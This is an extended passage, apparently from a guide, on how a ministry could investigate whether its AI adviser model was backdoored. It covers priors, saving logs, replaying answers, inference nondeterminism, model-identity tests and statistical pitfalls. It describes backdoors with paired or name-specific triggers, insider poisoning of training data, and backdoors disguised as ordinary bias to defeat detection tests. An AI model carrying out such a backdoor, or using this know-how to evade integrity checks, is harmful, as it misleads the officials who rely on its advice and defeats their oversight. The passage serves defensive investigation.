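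Propaganda websites could be a more direct route to slanted advice. Russia's Pravda network of about 150 sites has published millions of articles in a form that is easy to collect for AI training. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed how models behave. He cites a preliminary study in which only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The few answers that referred to Pravda sites were nearly all about narrow topics with little reliable coverage, which suggests that the chatbots had found the sites by searching the web. He concludes that no attack on the data used in the first stage of training appears to have given a model a meaningful ideological bias.

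None of these is a confirmed case of what the ministry suspects, and neither is CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek-R1. But Banerjee's conclusion does not cover every route. Suppliers mostly keep the data they use in later training stages private, and an insider could poison it without leaving anything on the public web.

Some sabotage may have occurred even if no cases have been confirmed. Suppose experts examined 300 models with a method that never missed a backdoor, and found none. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, since at that rate they would have had about a 5% chance of finding none. If their method missed half of all backdoors, the rate could be as high as 2%. To estimate a rate from the public record, the ministry would need to know how many models experts had examined and how thoroughly.

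### How strong the evidence has to be

The ministry can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, to work out how strong its evidence must be for any given prior. A prior of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Reaching 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, requires a likelihood ratio of 171.

| Prior probability of sabotage | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 95% |
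|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 171 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1,881 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | about 19,000 |

The invented case assumes a prior of 1 in 1,000. This matches the count of imaginary advisers above, but nobody has measured the numbers in that count.

With this prior, the ministry needs very strong evidence even to make sabotage as likely as not. A single finding would be enough if it always appeared when there was sabotage and appeared in only one in 999 innocent cases. Several weaker findings could also be enough together. For example, three independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 1,000. Skewed answers to three rewordings of one question would not be independent, because a single innocent bias could produce all three.

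### Hidden sabotage and chosen targets

One objection to a low prior is that successful sabotage goes unrecorded. Banerjee points out that victims are reluctant to admit that their systems were compromised, and attackers have no reason to reveal it. Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. If a backdoor in an adviser model works equally well, it may never be recorded, and a rate based on recorded cases will be too low.

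This is a good reason to raise the prior, but only to account for cases in which someone noticed a deliberate skew and wrongly put it down to ordinary bias. A backdoor that nobody notices does not lead anyone to flag a skew, so it is outside the reference class. If nine out of every ten deliberate skews had been misattributed in this way, the count would rise from one sabotaged adviser in 5,000 to ten, and the prior from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100.

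The objection does not show how large the correction should be. The ministry cannot treat the lack of known cases as a sign of skilful saboteurs either, because there would also be no known cases if nobody had sabotaged anything.

Another objection is that sabotage has no stable rate, because adversaries choose their targets. Banerjee and Aarne argue that attackers gain more reason to tamper with AI systems as governments come to rely on them. The value of the US defence department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A model that advises a defence ministry during a crisis is a far more attractive target than the average chatbot, so the rate of sabotage across all models may greatly understate the risk to that model.

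Attackers can also adapt to defences. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that activates only when two triggers are present, one of which would not occur in the supplier's own tests. As suppliers get better at finding simple backdoors, attackers may turn to designs like this, which would make past detection rates a worse guide to how common sabotage is now.

But a prior can be a judgement about one case instead of a stable rate, based on who would gain from skewing the advice and who had access to the model. If the ministry thinks its adviser is ten times as likely a target as the average one, it can multiply the number of sabotaged advisers by ten again. Together with the correction for missed cases, this gives 100 in 5,000 and a prior of a little under 1 in 10.

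The rows of the table therefore cover both objections. An official who rejects both can use a prior of 1 in 1,000, one who accepts either can use 1 in 100, and one who accepts both can use 1 in 10. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 would give these officials posteriors of about 2%, 17% and 69%. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 would give about 50%, 91% and 99%. If the ministry would respond the same way to all three posteriors, the officials don't need to agree on a prior. Otherwise, the ministry needs more evidence.

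An attacker who knows how investigators test models might design a backdoor to look like ordinary bias, for example by slanting the advice only slightly and only on a subject where other models are also biased. The tests would be worse at telling the two apart, so the ministry would have to assign its findings a lower likelihood ratio, whichever prior in its range it used.

The ministry also has to keep its prior separate from its evidence. If it learned that a foreign intelligence service had paid one of the supplier's engineers, it could raise the prior or treat the payment as a finding with its own likelihood ratio, but doing both would count the same fact twice. It should write down its range of priors before it sees any test results. Otherwise officials who already believe in sabotage could choose 1 in 10, and those who want to protect the supplier could choose 1 in 1,000.

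## Preserving the record and replaying the advice

Once the ministry has written down its range of priors, it needs findings to weigh against them. Investigators can get some by asking the model the logged questions again, but they should save the record before they test anything. Repeating the questions helps only if investigators can recreate the conditions that produced the original answers, and some of those conditions may be lost when the host updates the model or restarts a server.

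### The evidence to save

If the model runs on the ministry's own computers, officials can save everything in the table below. If it is a hosted model, which runs on computers belonging to the supplier or a cloud company, they cannot access part of the record.

| What to save | Why a replay needs it | What a customer of a hosted model can get |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt and system prompt, character for character | One changed phrase can remove a trigger | Its own text, but not instructions that the host adds |
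| The retrieved documents | They may have skewed the answer | Its own documents, but often not the results of a search that the host runs |
| The conversation history | Earlier answers influence later ones | All of it, if the customer keeps a log |
| The model's version and a hash of its files | The weights may have changed since | A version name, but no hash |
| The sampling settings and the seed | They control how the software draws each word | The settings it asked for, which the host may not have applied, and sometimes a seed |
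| The token probabilities | They show how close the model came to a different answer | A few of the highest, from a minority of endpoints |
| The software, hardware and number format | They affect rounding | Usually nothing |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering the file changes the code. With a saved hash, investigators can confirm months later that they are testing the weights that gave the advice, and the hash may also help them trace a culprit. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so reusing it reproduces the same sequence of random draws. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

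*API-TAIL* (2026), which describes a method for checking which model a host is running, explains that honest hosts choose different sampling settings, penalise repeated words to different degrees and add default system prompts, usually without documenting these choices. Token probabilities are also hard to get. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested endpoints (the addresses at which hosts offer models) through the OpenRouter gateway. Only 23% of those they could reach returned any token probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. A ministry that holds the weights can recompute the probabilities later from the saved text, but a customer of a hosted model has to record them when the model produces the text.

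### Why the same question gets different answers

One cause is the random draw of each token. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's score for each token by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here z is a token's score, T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. In the earlier example, "accept" had a probability of 60% and "refuse" 30%, so the odds were 2 to 1. If the temperature was 1, lowering it to 0.5 squares the odds, to 4 to 1. At zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the model always writes "accept". A replay at a lower temperature could therefore make the model look much more one-sided than it was when the officials used it.

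Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the answers can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

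A model's scores come from very long sums, which the processor splits into parts and computes in parallel. The split depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together, and that number depends on how many other people are using the server. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. The difference rarely matters unless two tokens are almost tied. Then it can change which one comes first, and every later token depends on that choice.

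In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but when a model is almost equally likely to answer "accept" or "refuse", the same kind of variation could change its advice.

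In some mixture-of-experts models, the answer to one user's question can also depend on the other questions in the same batch, as Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vosti*. This can happen because the model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and each expert can take only a limited number of tokens from each batch.

The host may also have changed the system without telling anyone. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months, looking for lasting shifts in token probabilities. They detected about 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at one host, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new software or hardware. They also cite three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached people using Grok on X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for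 the third. So people inside a supplier have made unauthorised changes to a model in public use, and such a change may be gone before anyone runs a replay.

### Deterministic serving and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation in its experiment by rewriting the small programs that do the model's arithmetic so that they split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The method is slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds after an improvement to one component. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running models, adopted the method. vLLM, another such program, has a similar mode.

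The slowdown can be greater on busy servers. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that the method cut the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs a repeatable answer can slow every other request in its batch, which cut output by 56% in one test. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why hosts mostly keep deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

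Zhao and colleagues keep the faster programs. Their system processes each new prompt separately, then fills every batch up to a fixed size with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's deterministic mode. It suits busy servers, but can be slower than vLLM's mode on a nearly idle one, where most of the work goes into the dummy tokens.

Deterministic modes do not always produce identical results. Qin and colleagues tested two configurations of vLLM's deterministic mode and two of SGLang's on two small models. They varied conditions such as the batch size and whether the server reused earlier calculations, then compared the models' raw scores bit by bit. Three of the four configurations matched every time on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test on Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the scores can change the text, but does not always do so. Qin and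 colleagues' own system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it runs on only one processor and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models. Even a system that works perfectly guarantees the same answer only with the same weights, settings, software and hardware.

The loss of speed matters much less to a ministry that asks 12 questions than to a company that serves millions of people. A ministry that runs its own adviser could leave a deterministic mode on throughout a crisis and save the seed with each answer. If a later replay with the same seed and setup gave a different answer, the ministry could rule out an unlucky draw and look for something that had changed. *DiFR* (2025) explains that sharing the seed leaves a host far fewer ways to produce a plausible answer, which makes tampering easier to detect.

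The ministry cannot do this retroactively. If the model gave the original answer in its ordinary mode, a deterministic replay may differ from it even though the weights are the same. Running a deterministic replay 60 times with the same seed is no more informative than running it once, because the answer would be the same each time.

### Reproducing a distribution of answers

Without a deterministic record, investigators should try to reproduce the distribution of the model's answers, meaning which answers it gives to a question and how often it gives each. Suppose the adviser model had a 75% chance of recommending concession on each of the 12 logged questions, and nobody has changed it since. The replayed answer to a question would agree with the log if both recommended concession or neither did, and the probability of that is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. If investigators replayed all 12 questions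 once, they should expect four or five answers to differ from the log. They therefore need to compare rates over many replays.

Some behaviours are much rarer, and many replays may pass without one. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of answers, and the replays are independent, the probability that k replays all miss it is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If a behaviour appears in 5% of answers, there is a 4.8% chance that it will not appear in any of 59 replays. Fifty-nine replays without the behaviour therefore rule out a rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 10% or more takes 29.

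The same formula gives a 95% confidence upper limit on the rate after k clean replays. Setting (1 − p)ᵏ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/k, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is about 5% after 60 clean replays, and further clean replays lower it but never to zero. The probability that the model is sound again depends on the prior, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% probability that it is sound.

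All of this assumes that the replay includes whatever triggers the behaviour. If a backdoor responds to a phrase in a retrieved document and investigators leave the document out, every replay will be clean whether or not the backdoor exists, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Investigators can lose a trigger without noticing, for example by paraphrasing a question, starting a new conversation or letting the system prompt show today's date. They should first reproduce the original conditions exactly, then remove things to find the cause.

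Investigators who only suspect that they have lost the trigger also learn little from clean replays. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the replay includes the trigger, and that a backdoor would affect 5% of answers when the trigger is present. If the backdoor exists, the probability that 59 replays are all clean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.048, or about 52%. If there is no backdoor and nothing else causes the behaviour, all 59 will be clean. Clean replays therefore only halve the odds of a backdoor, approximately, and more of them would hardly lower the odds further. If the trigger were certainly present, the same 59 replays would divide the odds by about 20.

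### Anthropic's three serving faults

A behaviour can also be hard to reproduce because it comes from the servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three faults in the company's infrastructure made its Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025.

The earliest fault began on 5 August, when the system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the system distributed requests began to increase the share. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A separate error on 25 August occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.

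The remaining fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The fault sometimes made the software discard the most probable token, depending on the batch size, unrelated operations before and after, and even whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

By the replay formula, an investigator could easily have missed such faults. At a rate of 0.8%, there is a 62% chance that 60 replays would all be free of faults, and it would take 373 to have 95% confidence of seeing at least one. At 16%, 18 would be enough. But these figures assume that every request has the same independent chance of a fault, and Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. One user might get mostly bad answers while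 another noticed nothing. Sixty replays in a single session could therefore provide little more evidence than one, so investigators should spread them over different sessions, accounts and times of day.

Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, but it reversed the change on that model anyway. Its usual evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the faults. A ministry should not assume that its supplier has, or can look at, a better record than its own.

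These faults made answers worse in general, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they favoured one side of any argument. A similar fault would therefore poorly explain a steady lean towards concession. But if sticky routing sent all three crisis sessions to a faulty server and the comparison questions to a sound one, an investigator could mistake a difference between servers for a difference between countries.

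### Testing whether a model is the same

A host may also have changed the model since the original advice was given, or may never have run the one it advertised. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as a host's endpoint and a copy of the published weights. They compared answers position by position to see whether two from different sources matched less closely than two from the same source. They then repeated the comparison many times with both sets drawn from the published weights to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

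With an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money), so it would typically miss about a quarter of them. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

But honest hosts use different settings, and a test that ignores this will raise false alarms. When *API-TAIL* adjusted Gao and colleagues' test and a rival one for the usual range of settings, neither had any power to detect a host that secretly used another model for 10% of 200 requests. *API-TAIL*'s own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. Since a host's settings tend to shift all the answers together, the method corrects for that shift and counts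 the answers that are still unusually surprising. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints, and its median power across 16 combinations of model and settings was 99%. Its power was zero in one combination, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. A tampered copy might resemble the original even more closely.

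*API-TAIL* needs the weights of the advertised model, which suppliers of closed models do not release. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the supplier's official endpoint for comparison instead, so its method suits a customer who buys access through a reseller. Its questions cover facts so obscure that the model can only just answer consistently. The model may get some of them wrong in the same way every time, and other models are less likely to repeat its mistakes. The test counts how often the reseller's answers differ from the official ones, allowing for how often the official endpoint differs from itself. It detected all 155 substitutions in a controlled trial, with no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine endpoints. In the field it flagged seven of 28 endpoints.

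Other tests detect whether an endpoint has changed since an earlier date. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and compare the probabilities of the first token in the reply with those recorded earlier. In their experiments, this could detect a single step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for endpoints that reveal no probabilities. It finds prompts where two tokens are almost tied for first place, because even a tiny change to the model can then change the reply. Both methods require a baseline from before the change, which a ministry will not have if it starts measuring only when it becomes suspicious.

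A difference between the official copy of a model and the ministry's copy is weak evidence of sabotage, because differences are common and hosts have ordinary commercial reasons for them. Sabotage is also possible when the copies match. If the supplier's training data contained poisoned documents, both copies would have the same backdoor and would pass every test of identity.

These tests are more useful against someone who tampers with the model after delivery. Retraining a model on one subject usually affects its answers on others. For example, Gao and colleagues could detect training on computer code from how a model continued Wikipedia passages. A ministry might therefore detect an added backdoor without knowing its trigger, although lighter retraining methods that alter the model through a small set of added weights are harder to detect. If the ministry took a baseline on the day of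 delivery and repeated the test daily, it could also date any change it detected to within about a day, and then ask who had access at the time.

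## How much a small number of logged answers can show

If the host has replaced the adviser model since the crisis, the ministry cannot replay the questions under the original conditions, and its log of 12 answers may be all it has. Nine of them advise concession, compared with a baseline of 40% for other countries. A simple test suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the evidence is weaker than the test implies, and even a much longer log could not distinguish sabotage from an ordinary bias that produces the same number of recommendations to concede.

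### The binomial test

The usual test for a count like this is the binomial test. It starts from the assumption that nothing has skewed the advice, so that each answer independently has a 40% chance of advising concession. The probability of exactly k concessions in n answers is then

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where p is the 40% baseline and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. For 12 answers, this gives 1.25% for nine concessions, 0.25% for ten and 0.03% for 11 or 12. The total, about 1.5%, is the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the assumption is true. The test is one-sided because it counts only an excess of concessions. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. Eight concessions would have had a p-value of 5.7%, so nine is the smallest number that passes.

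A p-value of 1.5% does not mean that the advice has a 98.5% chance of being skewed. In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a Royal Statistical Society report on suspected medical misconduct, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) warn that people often misread p-values this way, a form of the prosecutor's fallacy. Twelve answers also give only a rough estimate of the size of a skew. Nine concessions are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 95%.

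### What weakens the result

Answers within a session are probably not independent, since each may reflect the earlier ones. Statisticians describe how closely such answers agree with a correlation, r, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. If each session has m answers, then n answers contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones. The ministry's sessions have four answers each, so with a correlation of 0.5 its 12 answers are worth 12/2.5, or about five. Four concessions out of five, the closest that five answers can come to 75%, would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

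Kaplan (2026) had a similar problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, when he tested whether retraining had changed models' behaviour. He asked most of his questions in six different wordings. Since a model tends to answer all six alike, he treated each question, not each wording, as one independent piece of evidence. If the ministry treated each session this way, it would have three pieces of evidence.

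The binomial test also treats the 40% baseline as exact. If the baseline came from only 30 comparison answers, 12 of which advised concession, a test that accounts for the uncertainty in the baseline gives a p-value of 4.3%. The baseline is also an average over countries, and the rate can vary between countries for innocent reasons. Suppose about two-thirds of countries have rates between 25% and 55%, as in a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 6. Then there is a 7% chance that at least nine of 12 answers for a randomly chosen country advise concession.

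Reviewers may have looked at other countries before settling on this one. If they looked at 12 answers for each of 20 countries, and the true rate was 40% for all of them, the chance that at least one country would reach nine concessions is 1 − (1 − 0.0153)²⁰, or 26.5%. If rates vary for innocent reasons, as described above, the chance is 77%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 countries the threshold is 0.25%, so a country would need 11 concessions in 12 answers to pass. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing language models. The library applies a correction of this kind to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. The ministry can do the same only if its reviewers recorded every comparison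 they made.

Even a reviewer who looked at only one log may have chosen it because of its answers. If officials tested only logs with at least nine concessions, every log they tested would meet that threshold even if the model were sound, so the 1.5% would be meaningless. One remedy is to leave out the answers that raised the suspicion. If all four answers in the first session advised concession and this prompted an official to read the rest, the test would use only the other eight answers. Those contain five concessions, and a sound model would produce at least that many by chance 17% of the time.

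Someone also has to decide which answers count as concessions. An answer that recommends opening talks while keeping troops in place could be labeled either way. Reclassifying one of the nine would raise the p-value to 5.7%, and reclassifying two would raise it to 16%. A reviewer who already suspects sabotage may, without noticing, label doubtful answers in ways that support that suspicion. The ministry can reduce this risk by writing down the rules first and hiding the country's name from whoever labels the answers.

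### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

A Dutch murder case shows how much damage these errors can do. On 24 March 2003 a court in The Hague sentenced Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, to life imprisonment. The next year an appeal court found her guilty of seven murders and three attempted murders. At her first trial, a law psychologist named Elffers had estimated a 1 in 342 million probability that she would be present at so many deaths and emergencies by chance.

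Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) re-examined his figures in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*. The figures covered 1,734 shifts and 27 incidents on three wards at two hospitals. De Berk had worked 201 of the shifts and was present at 14 of the incidents. If incidents had been spread evenly over shifts, she would have been present at about three.

Elffers calculated a separate p-value for each ward and multiplied the three together. This is a mistake because p-values are below 1, so their product shrinks with every ward added, even if nothing unusual happened on any of them. A nurse who worked on several wards would look guiltier than one who worked on a single ward. When Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong pooled the wards, the figure for de Berk went from 1 in 342 million to 1 in 3.8 million. The ministry would make the same mistake if it tested each session separately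 and multiplied the p-values. If the nine concessions were spread evenly over three sessions, each session would have a p-value of 18%, and the product would be 0.6%, well below the correct 1.5%.

Allowing the incident rate to differ between nurses changed the result more. Elffers had assumed that an incident was equally likely on every nurse's shift, but nurses decide when to call a doctor, and some do so more readily than others. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong let the rate vary and got a probability of 1 in 49 from the same data. That figure is also uncertain, because their model implies a two-thirds chance that one of two randomly chosen nurses has at least double the other's rate, and they knew of no research on how much nurses really differ. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* that there is no single correct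 way to use statistics in a case like this. Two of them had been expert witnesses for the defence.

Elffers tried to allow for the search for a suspect by multiplying the p-value for one ward by 27, the number of nurses who worked there. But he assumed that the ward had recently had far more incidents than usual. It had even more two years earlier, when the ward had a different name, and the hospital's director had not told the investigators this.

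The data were also unreliable. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relied heavily on the memories of people who knew what they were looking for. Green and colleagues use an invented case to show how a small bias can mislead a court. A nurse is present at 10 of 16 suspicious deaths, and the p-value is 0.378 after allowing for the higher death rate in the mornings. If investigators judge two more deaths on the nurse's shifts suspicious, and two fewer on other shifts, the p-value falls to 0.031.

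The judges had asked de Berk to explain why so many of her patients died, and she could not. Independent experts later found many possible causes that the original investigation had missed or ignored. After new medical evidence emerged, a court retried the case and acquitted her in 2010. A supplier may likewise be unable to explain why its model leans towards concession, and that is little evidence of sabotage.

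### Statistical power

A small log can also miss a real skew. Suppose the model's true rate of concession in this dispute is 60% instead of 40%. The test requires at least nine concessions in 12 answers, so its statistical power, the chance that it detects a shift of this size, is only 23%. If the log had contained seven concessions, the ministry would have had no good reason to conclude that the advice was free of skew.

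Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. To detect a shift from 40% to 60%, they need about 37 independent answers by the standard approximation, and a few more for the exact test. If answers within a session have a correlation of 0.5, they need about 93 answers, or about 23 sessions of four questions each. In a replay, investigators can avoid this increase by asking each question in a new conversation, but they risk losing whatever triggered the skewed answers.

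Low power also exaggerates the skews that pass the test. Only a log with nine or more concessions can pass, so any log that passes shows a rate of at least 75%, even if the true rate is 60%. Kaplan had a similar experience. In a preliminary run, retraining a model on harmful medical advice made it about 18 percentage points more likely to choose options that expanded its own resources or role. He chose that behaviour for further study partly because the shift was so large, but when he wrote new questions to measure it, he found a shift of 12 points. The ministry should therefore plan its next test around a smaller skew than the one in its log.

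Comparing answers with and without a suspected trigger takes more data, because both rates are unknown. For 80% power in a two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, the number of answers needed in each group is approximately

2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates with and without the trigger. To tell 60% from 40%, this gives about 95 answers in each group. A rate of 75% would need only 28, and one of 50% would need 385. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers.

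Rates near 50% are also the hardest to compare, because p(1 − p) in the formula is largest there. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a shift of about three points in a model that gave the preferred answer 95% of the time, but only shifts of about 8 to 11 points in one that gave it 63% of the time. A ministry whose model concedes in 40% of ordinary cases is closer to the second situation.

### Why a longer log does not identify sabotage

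More answers can settle whether the advice is skewed, but they can't distinguish sabotage from ordinary bias if both would produce the same rate of concession. Suppose either would raise the rate to 75%. The table shows what the ministry would learn from longer logs with the same proportion of concessions, assuming all the answers are independent.

| Concessions in the log | Likelihood ratio for a rate of 75% against a rate of 40% | Likelihood ratio for sabotage against ordinary bias |
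|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | about 21 | 1 |
| 18 of 24 | about 430 | 1 |
| 90 of 120 | about 15 trillion | 1 |

The ratio of 21 does not apply to the ministry's prior for sabotage, because the ratio compares a skewed model with an unskewed one, and the prior of 1 in 1,000 already concerns models with a suspicious skew. The probability that the skew is deliberate is still 1 in 1,000 after nine concessions in 12 answers, or 90 in 120.

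The two explanations might predict different rates. Saboteurs might prefer large skews, for example, so that a rate near 75% is twice as common among sabotaged models as among biased ones. Such a rate would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of sabotage. A longer log would measure the rate more precisely, but the ratio would not rise above 2.

Two of the medical cases that Green and colleagues describe show the difference between evidence of a cluster and evidence of its cause. Jane Bolding, an American nurse, was the primary nurse for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of this happening by chance were about 1 in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her in 1988 because the figures showed that she was present but did not connect her to a crime. Harold Shipman, an English doctor, also had an unusually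 high number of patient deaths, but a first police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. Police then discovered altered wills and medical records, and lethal doses of sedatives given to healthy patients. Such findings are much more likely if a doctor is a murderer than if his patients are very ill.

The ministry needs a test in which sabotage and ordinary bias would produce different results. Suppose it suspects a backdoor that responds only to the exact name of the country. Investigators could replace the name with that of the capital, which still identifies the country. The backdoor would then stay inactive and the rate of concession would fall to 40%, whereas a general bias about the country would keep it at 75%. If investigators asked 12 such questions and got five concessions, the likelihood ratio would be about 20 in favour of the backdoor. Those 12 answers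 would be more useful for distinguishing the two explanations than thousands more of the kind already in the log.

That figure depends on which answers ordinary bias would be expected to produce. Murray and colleagues found that ordinary training can tie a behaviour to an incidental phrase, so some innocent biases may also depend on the exact name. If half of them do, the same five concessions have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9. To raise the ratio much further, investigators have to find out how ordinary biases behave, because collecting more answers would barely change it.

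### Audits of the Pravda network's influence

Two 2025 audits of chatbots show how the choice of questions affects both the rate of false answers and its interpretation. The first, by the misinformation tracker NewsGuard, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Russia's Pravda network of websites 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). According to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, the audit tested the chatbots on 15 false narratives that the network had spread.

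The 5% figure that Banerjee cites comes from the second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, using four separate instances of each in Britain and four in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, only 21 supported a false claim. How often the chatbots cited Pravda sites varied greatly with the type of question.

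| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims that the press has widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Obscure claims found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The chatbots cited the Pravda network in one in eight answers about obscure claims and in none about well-known claims, so an auditor who asked only about well-known claims would have concluded that they never cited it. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users see Pravda links, because nobody knows how often they ask each kind of question.

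Different questions probably explain only part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues included five of NewsGuard's claims among their 13, but tested fewer chatbots and asked for a yes or no answer. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing its full set of prompts, and for treating claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation as if it had repeated them. Their own sample is also smaller than it looks, because asking the same 13 questions 32 times each provides much less evidence about other questions than about those 13.

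Alyukov and colleagues designed their questions to compare two explanations. The first was "grooming", in which Russia floods the web with falsehoods so that AI models absorb them. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. The second was a "data void", a topic with so little reliable coverage that a chatbot uses whatever it can find. In that case, the links would appear mainly in answers about obscure claims, which is what the researchers found.

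This is better evidence about the cause than the overall rate, because the two explanations lead to different predictions. But it counts only against a campaign that affects every topic. An attacker who deliberately targeted topics with little coverage would produce the same results. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely, because the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material on all subjects rather than concentrating on obscure ones.

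### Searching for a trigger

If replays are possible, investigators may want to test a long list of names, places and phrases to see which one makes the model concede more often. As with CrowdStrike's 120 altered prompts, some will pass a 5% test by chance. If there are 1,000 candidates and none has any effect, about 50 will pass. An investigator who reported only the one with the lowest p-value would be presenting a chance result as evidence of a trigger.

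A Bonferroni correction limits the false positives that come from testing many candidate triggers, but it requires moderately larger samples. To detect a shift from 40% to 60% with 80% power after correcting for 1,000 candidates, investigators need about 290 answers in each group instead of 95. They need that many for every candidate, and the true trigger may not be on the list. If the backdoor responds only to two phrases together, as in the design that Banerjee and Aarne describe, the 1,000 candidates make 499,500 pairs to test.

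Separating the search from the confirmation usually requires fewer answers. Investigators can search one set of answers as freely as they like, choose the most promising candidate, and test only that one on new questions. Because they make only one planned comparison, 95 new answers in each group are enough and the 5% threshold needs no correction. Investigators cannot reuse the answers that suggested the candidate for this test, because those will make it look better than it is.

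For this to work, investigators have to fix the test before they see the new answers. They should write down the trigger, the questions, the number of answers, the rules for classifying an answer as a concession, and the result that would count as confirmation. A copy held by someone outside the team would show that they did not change the plan. Kaplan fixed the main comparison for each experiment in advance and labelled later analyses as exploratory.

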